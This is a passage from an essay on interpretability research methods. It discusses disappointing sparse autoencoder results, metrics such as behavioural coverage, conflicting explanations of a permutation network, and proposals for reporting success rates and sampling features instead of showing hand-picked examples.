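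The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE features did worse. Probes using at least five SAE features nearly matched the linear probe on familiar data but fell further behind it on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations improved the results, but they were still worse than the linear probe's.

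The one success of SAEs was to show that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences, which might otherwise have misled the linear probe. They acknowledge that this made the final comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, though they think they could have found the same differences by other means.

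They say these results alone would not have changed their strategy. They also cite other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and known flaws such as missing features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even where SAEs had first looked promising, such as at spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post on the same project. In a comparison covered by the survey of 138 studies, a method for controlling which language a model writes in scored 84.5 using the model's ordinary activity and 42.3 using SAE features. The two versions worked at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

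This history mostly supports the view that weak practical results lowered expectations. The DeepMind team also had better evidence than a few highlighted features, since several of its members had worked on the blinded ratings of randomly drawn features from gated and JumpReLU autoencoders. They could have been right about how many features were readable and still have overestimated how useful those features would be.

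Smith and colleagues also point to measurement as a source of wasted effort. They want future work to focus much less on improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, which many SAE papers had used to compare methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on the tasks people care about. Olah and Jermyn had a similar fear, that researchers would carefully optimise a number without knowing what it measured.

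But selection may have played a part. Smith and colleagues remark that when someone types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the features that activate often don't seem to have a clear explanation. A random sample of features from a dictionary can miss this problem because it rarely includes the few that activate very often. Even a random sample could therefore have left the team too optimistic about what it would see in practice.

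Researchers also disagree about how much the negative results should change people's views. Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. Researchers who train a probe already know which concept they want and have labelled examples of it, so they may not need to break the model's activity down into features. On this view, the result is stronger evidence against the usefulness of interpretability for such tasks than against the claim that SAEs find real concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that a method worth so much investment should be useful for tasks people care about, and that the size of the performance gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

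Marks had less to revise because he had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping similar activity, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. He agreed that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model probably needed to lower their expectations a lot. The two researchers had seen much of the same published evidence, and their disagreement seems to come more from what they had hoped to do with SAEs than from any failure to notice cherry-picking.

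In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Such a change can leave the expected benefit the same, because a 5 per cent chance of 100 units of benefit is worth as much on average as a 50 per cent chance of ten. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the new strategy, he says SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

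The concern about usefulness extends beyond SAEs. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues describe growing worry that interpretability research has had little practical impact. They argue for judging the research by whether it helps people make concrete decisions.

There is less evidence about money and staff time. Smith and colleagues speculate that the field is "somewhat over invested in SAEs", but give no figures. They link the investment to hopes that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability, but don't say how much selected examples contributed to those hopes.

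Disappointing results can explain why expectations fell, but not why they had been so high. Striking examples may have helped raise them, along with encouraging ratings of random features, improving reconstruction scores and early comparisons with weak alternatives. These explanations are hard to separate in hindsight because people tend to misremember what they believed. Forecasts like Casper's would help if many researchers made them before each major paper and included the success rate they expected on a random sample. If those forecasts rose after a paper with striking examples and then proved too high, that would be good evidence that the examples had misled people.

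## How to report success rates and choose examples

Readers can check a forecast of a method's success rate only if someone later publishes the rate. Two proposals from 2026 would make publication more likely: a set of measurements for each study to report, and a shared system in which researchers would work out reporting rules together. However, neither includes a direct request for the number of cases that researchers tried.

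### A protocol and a coverage score

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues complain that papers often report carefully selected examples, or behaviours on which a method does well, and may leave out negative results, failures and coverage statistics. They recommend a protocol with five steps:

1. Specify the model, layers and behaviour, and prepare a set of test prompts with clear criteria for success.
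2. Choose baselines for comparison, such as random directions or single neurons.
3. Apply the method several times, with different random seeds and settings.
4. Measure five things: whether the method's importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the findings are, whether the components it names really cause the behaviour, and whether people can understand and use the result.
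5. Report all five, including the unfavourable ones, along with failures, unexplained behaviours and comparisons with the baselines.

One of their measures of how much an explanation covers is behavioural coverage. Let S be the components that supposedly produce a behaviour, and let B be the behaviour, represented by a set of prompts. For a prompt x, the researchers score the model's performance, replace the activity of S with reference values, and score the performance again. The effect of S on that prompt is

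s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the model and M is the performance score. Coverage is then

Coverage(S, B) = average over prompts x in B of 1(|s(S, x)| ≥ τ).

The threshold τ is the smallest effect that counts as meaningful, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of prompts on which the components have a meaningful effect.

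Suppose, for example, that M is the probability of the right answer, τ is 0.1, and B has 200 prompts. Replacing the components lowers the probability by at least 0.1 on 120 prompts, raises it by at least 0.1 on 20, and changes it by less than 0.1 on the other 60. Coverage is 140 out of 200, or 70 per cent. This includes the 20 prompts on which the components made the right answer less likely, because the formula ignores the sign of the effect. It would be better to report the decreases (60 per cent) and increases (10 per cent) separately.

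Coverage also tends to rise with the number of components in S, and replacing the whole model would affect almost every prompt. High coverage therefore means little unless a random set of the same number of components has much lower coverage. Barez and colleagues recommend this comparison when testing whether components are necessary, and it would be just as useful here.

They admit that thresholds may have no theoretical basis, that measuring all five things could be impractical for large studies, and that human ratings are slow, expensive and subjective. I would add that coverage is limited in what it counts.

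Coverage describes prompts within one behaviour, so researchers who tried 30 behaviours and wrote up the best one could follow all five steps of the protocol and still report 90 per cent coverage. The protocol needs an earlier step to record every behaviour that anyone tried.

### Two explanations of one small network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, from June 2026, starts from two peer-reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same task in the same kind of network. The network is given two permutations, which are ways of reordering a list, and learns to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. For a list of five items, there are 120 possible answers.

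Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. In their account, it represents permutations a and b as matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The right answer gets the highest score. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded instead that the network sorts permutations into sets, such as all those that put item 5 first. Each neuron helps to rule out one such set, and 25 tests of this kind are enough to identify any permutation of five items.

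Both teams backed their accounts with experiments on the network's internal activity. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later found structure that both had missed and showed that each team had described part of how the network works. They also tested their own explanation on 100 newly trained networks. For each network, a program used the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. The guarantee was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks. A similar program based on the account by Stander and colleagues gave a guarantee of zero for all 100.

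The 45 per cent is an unusually clear success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 36 to 55 per cent. Wu and colleagues also describe two ways in which networks departed from their explanation. They report an average guarantee of 50.4 per cent across all the networks and 91.7 per cent across the 55 that departed in neither way, and they claim to understand only "roughly half" of the networks. The true share could be higher, because a weak guarantee can also come from an inefficient proof.

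Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier study's interventions on a network that could not fit that study's explanation, and the results still appeared to support it. If a wrong explanation can pass a test, a high pass rate on that test is weak evidence, however many networks the researchers try.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes handling such conflicts through continuous collaborative reviewing. Researchers would post replications, failures and half-finished results on a public platform, where others could comment on a single graph or continue an abandoned experiment. Anyone could open a "Proposed Guideline" page and argue for a rule using results on the platform. Professional auditors could later adopt the rules that held up. Software would also track which results each claim depends on, and warn people following the claim if one of those results proved wrong.

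The paper's draft rule on cherry-picking is to test a method on random samples or complete datasets and report the negative cases. The paper also lists hand-picked cases with no attempt at falsification as a warning sign for auditors.

The dispute over permutations is an imperfect argument for the platform, because an ordinary paper resolved it with a stricter test. The platform's main advantage would be collecting failures that nobody would write up as a paper, but researchers get little credit for posting those. The proposal would let them build public portfolios of reviews and negative results, which might help if employers came to value them. The platform had no active users when the paper appeared, so there is no evidence yet of how many failures people would post.

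### What a complete report contains

Researchers don't need to wait for a platform to report a success rate properly. The table lists what a reader needs.

| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | The full list of features, prompts or networks available, and how the researchers compiled it |
| Number attempted | Every case that anyone started, including those they soon abandoned |
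| Standard of success | The test that a case had to pass, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the results |
| Judges | Who decided, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which method each case came from |
| Exclusions | Each reason for leaving cases out, and how many it removed |
| Uncertainty | The raw counts and a confidence interval |
| Examples | Random examples beside the highlighted ones, as Nanda advises, with the rule for choosing each |
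| Failures | The main kinds, how many there were of each, and some examples |

For causal claims, *Position* would add the assumptions under which the experiment supports the claim.

Researchers can use a list of concepts written down in advance as a sampling frame. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside commentary on Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, doubts that the method could find "called-shot" features, which are features somebody named beforehand. Researchers could test this by listing 100 concepts, searching for a feature for each, and reporting how many they found. A random sample of features can't test this, because it contains only features the method found.

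Researchers should report when they set their standard of success, because plans change. When Bai and colleagues tested their auditing agents, 23.3 per cent of projects failed the check on whether the researchers had carried out their stated plan. A change of plan can be sensible, but readers should be able to see it.

A paper should report how many cases it excluded as well as why. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether code written by a language model is correct, skips prompts longer than 550 characters. The rule is clear, but its effect depends on whether it removes 2 per cent of the prompts or 60 per cent. A paper should also report how many features it excluded because they were dead or failed a filter.

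Complete counts are also useful for describing results. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, gives the average, median, smallest and largest graph sizes for all 86 features whose causes it traced. After pruning, the median graph had 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features. These figures help readers judge whether a graph in an illustration is unusually small. To calculate a success rate, readers would also need to know how many of the graphs somebody could explain.

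### One claim, rewritten

Suppose that a paper says "our method reveals interpretable circuits". The claim would be true if the method had worked once. Here is an invented example of a fuller version:

> We wrote 400 factual questions, 400 sums and 400 translation tasks, drew 20 of each at random, and excluded none of the 60. Before making any graphs, we decided what would count as a success. Two readers from outside the project, working separately for up to 30 minutes, had to give the same account of how the model reached its answer, and an intervention based on that account had to change the answer as predicted. The method succeeded on 15 of the 60 prompts (25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16 to 37 per cent), comprising 11 factual questions, three sums and one translation. Among the 45 failures, 18 graphs didn't show why the model attended to the decisive word, 12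 consisted mainly of error nodes, eight led to no shared account, and seven led to a shared account that failed the intervention test. We also mixed in 20 decoy graphs with shuffled feature labels, and the readers gave a shared account of one. Our first figure shows a success that we chose for its clarity, and our second shows six prompts drawn at random from the 60.

This takes three short paragraphs, and readers can use it to work out rates for other purposes. Someone who only wants hypotheses might not need the intervention test, and without it the method succeeded on 22 prompts, or 37 per cent. Someone working on attention can see that fixing the attention problem would raise the original rate to 55 per cent at most.

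The breakdown also shows how easily exclusions could inflate the rate. If the researchers had dropped the 30 prompts with attention problems or too many error nodes, they could have reported success on half of the "suitable" prompts. That figure would be useful only to someone who could tell which prompts were suitable before making the graphs.

### Objections to reporting a rate

One objection is that nobody knows what success means in a young field. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* replies that early rules would reveal where researchers disagree, that the community could revise them, and that general techniques such as steering will outlast particular tools. This reply is only partly convincing, since sparse autoencoders went from great promise to lower priority at Google DeepMind within a few years, and detailed rules for them might have dated just as quickly. But researchers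 can report the sampling frame and the number of cases attempted for any technique. Those who are still exploring can say so, give a rough count of what they looked at, and use a provisional standard.

Olah and Jermyn's worry about misleading metrics also applies to the choice of standard. Reporting the result under two standards, as with the 25 and 37 per cent above, at least shows readers how much the result depends on the standard.

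The same comparison helps answer the objection that a number gives false precision. The interval of 16 to 37 per cent covers only sampling error. Dropping the intervention test moves the estimate from the middle of that interval to its upper end, so the choice of standard matters about as much as sampling error. Reporting "15 of 60" is therefore better than reporting "25.0 per cent".

Researchers could also raise their rate by choosing easy prompts. In the invented case, the method succeeded on 55 per cent of factual questions, 15 per cent of sums and 5 per cent of translations. If factual questions had made up 80 per cent of the prompts and the other two kinds 10 per cent each, the expected rate would have been

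0.8 × 55 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 46 per cent.

A different mix of prompts could nearly double a method's success rate without making the method any better. Reporting the rate for each kind of prompt largely solves this problem, because readers can then weight the rates by their own mix. Comparisons between methods should use the same prompts.

Keeping records mostly takes human attention. *CodeCircuit* automatically records each graph's task, step and file location, and whether the code was correct. A similar program could add a blank field for the verdict. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that making and simplifying one graph took 14 to 24 minutes on a single processor, so 60 graphs would take 14 to 24 hours of unattended computing. Reading them would take longer. Lindsey and colleagues give one or two hours per prompt for an overall picture,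 so each reader would need 60 to 120 hours for 60 prompts. A limit of 30 minutes per prompt would cut this to 30 hours at most, though it would probably lower the success rate.

That is feasible for a major paper but a lot for a small project, which could instead sample 20 prompts and accept a wide confidence interval. Readers would still learn far more from this than from three hand-picked graphs.

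Competition may be the harder problem, because a paper that reports success on 15 of 60 prompts can look worse than a rival that shows three beautiful graphs and gives no rate, even if the rival's method works less often. This gives authors a reason not to report their success rates, and a rule that applied to everyone would remove it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites a precedent in biology, the MIAME standard, which lists the minimum information that researchers should report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Reviewers of interpretability papers could start by asking how many cases the researchers tried.

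### Releasing every feature and graph

Authors can also publish everything and let readers draw their own samples. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with pages for every feature in 90 dictionaries. They used detailed studies of a few features as an existence proof, and a separate analysis of the whole set to support the claim that the typical feature is interpretable. They also published a view of 25 texts that shows every feature active on each token, including the very common features that random draws tend to miss.

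Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs on open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Anyone can now choose 60 prompts and measure a success rate on those models, though not on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the one-in-four estimate. The release also included graphs that Anthropic's team had not yet analysed, so the team can't have picked them for being easy to explain, although someone still chose the prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* releases its feature groups from before and after a stability filter, so readers can see what the filter removed.

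Full release gives readers a complete list to sample from, but it doesn't show how many training runs the researchers rejected, which prompts they abandoned or what they counted as success. Outsiders also have to draw any sample and rate the features themselves. At one minute per feature, looking through a random sample of 100 would take less than two hours, a dictionary of 4,096 would take 68 hours, and one of 131,072 would take more than a working year.

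Most readers will probably start with whatever the website or paper shows them first. Neuronpedia's front page labels some releases "Featured" and lists them ahead of those from the wider community. Bricken and colleagues recommend starting with the dictionary they studied most closely. This guidance helps newcomers, but it means that some features and graphs get far more attention than others.

Public checking can be selective in the same way. The reader who asked about called-shot features also questioned the label of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Judging by eye from a published graph, the reader estimated that the label fitted only at very high activations, which made up less than 10 per cent of the total. The published data made this criticism possible, but the feature was the most famous one in the paper. Readers might never check an obscure feature with an equally doubtful label.

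Authors could reduce this problem by making their online collections open on a random page, or by listing the ID numbers of 50 randomly drawn features in the paper. If they also published their verdict on each feature, readers could check the success rate as well as the examples.
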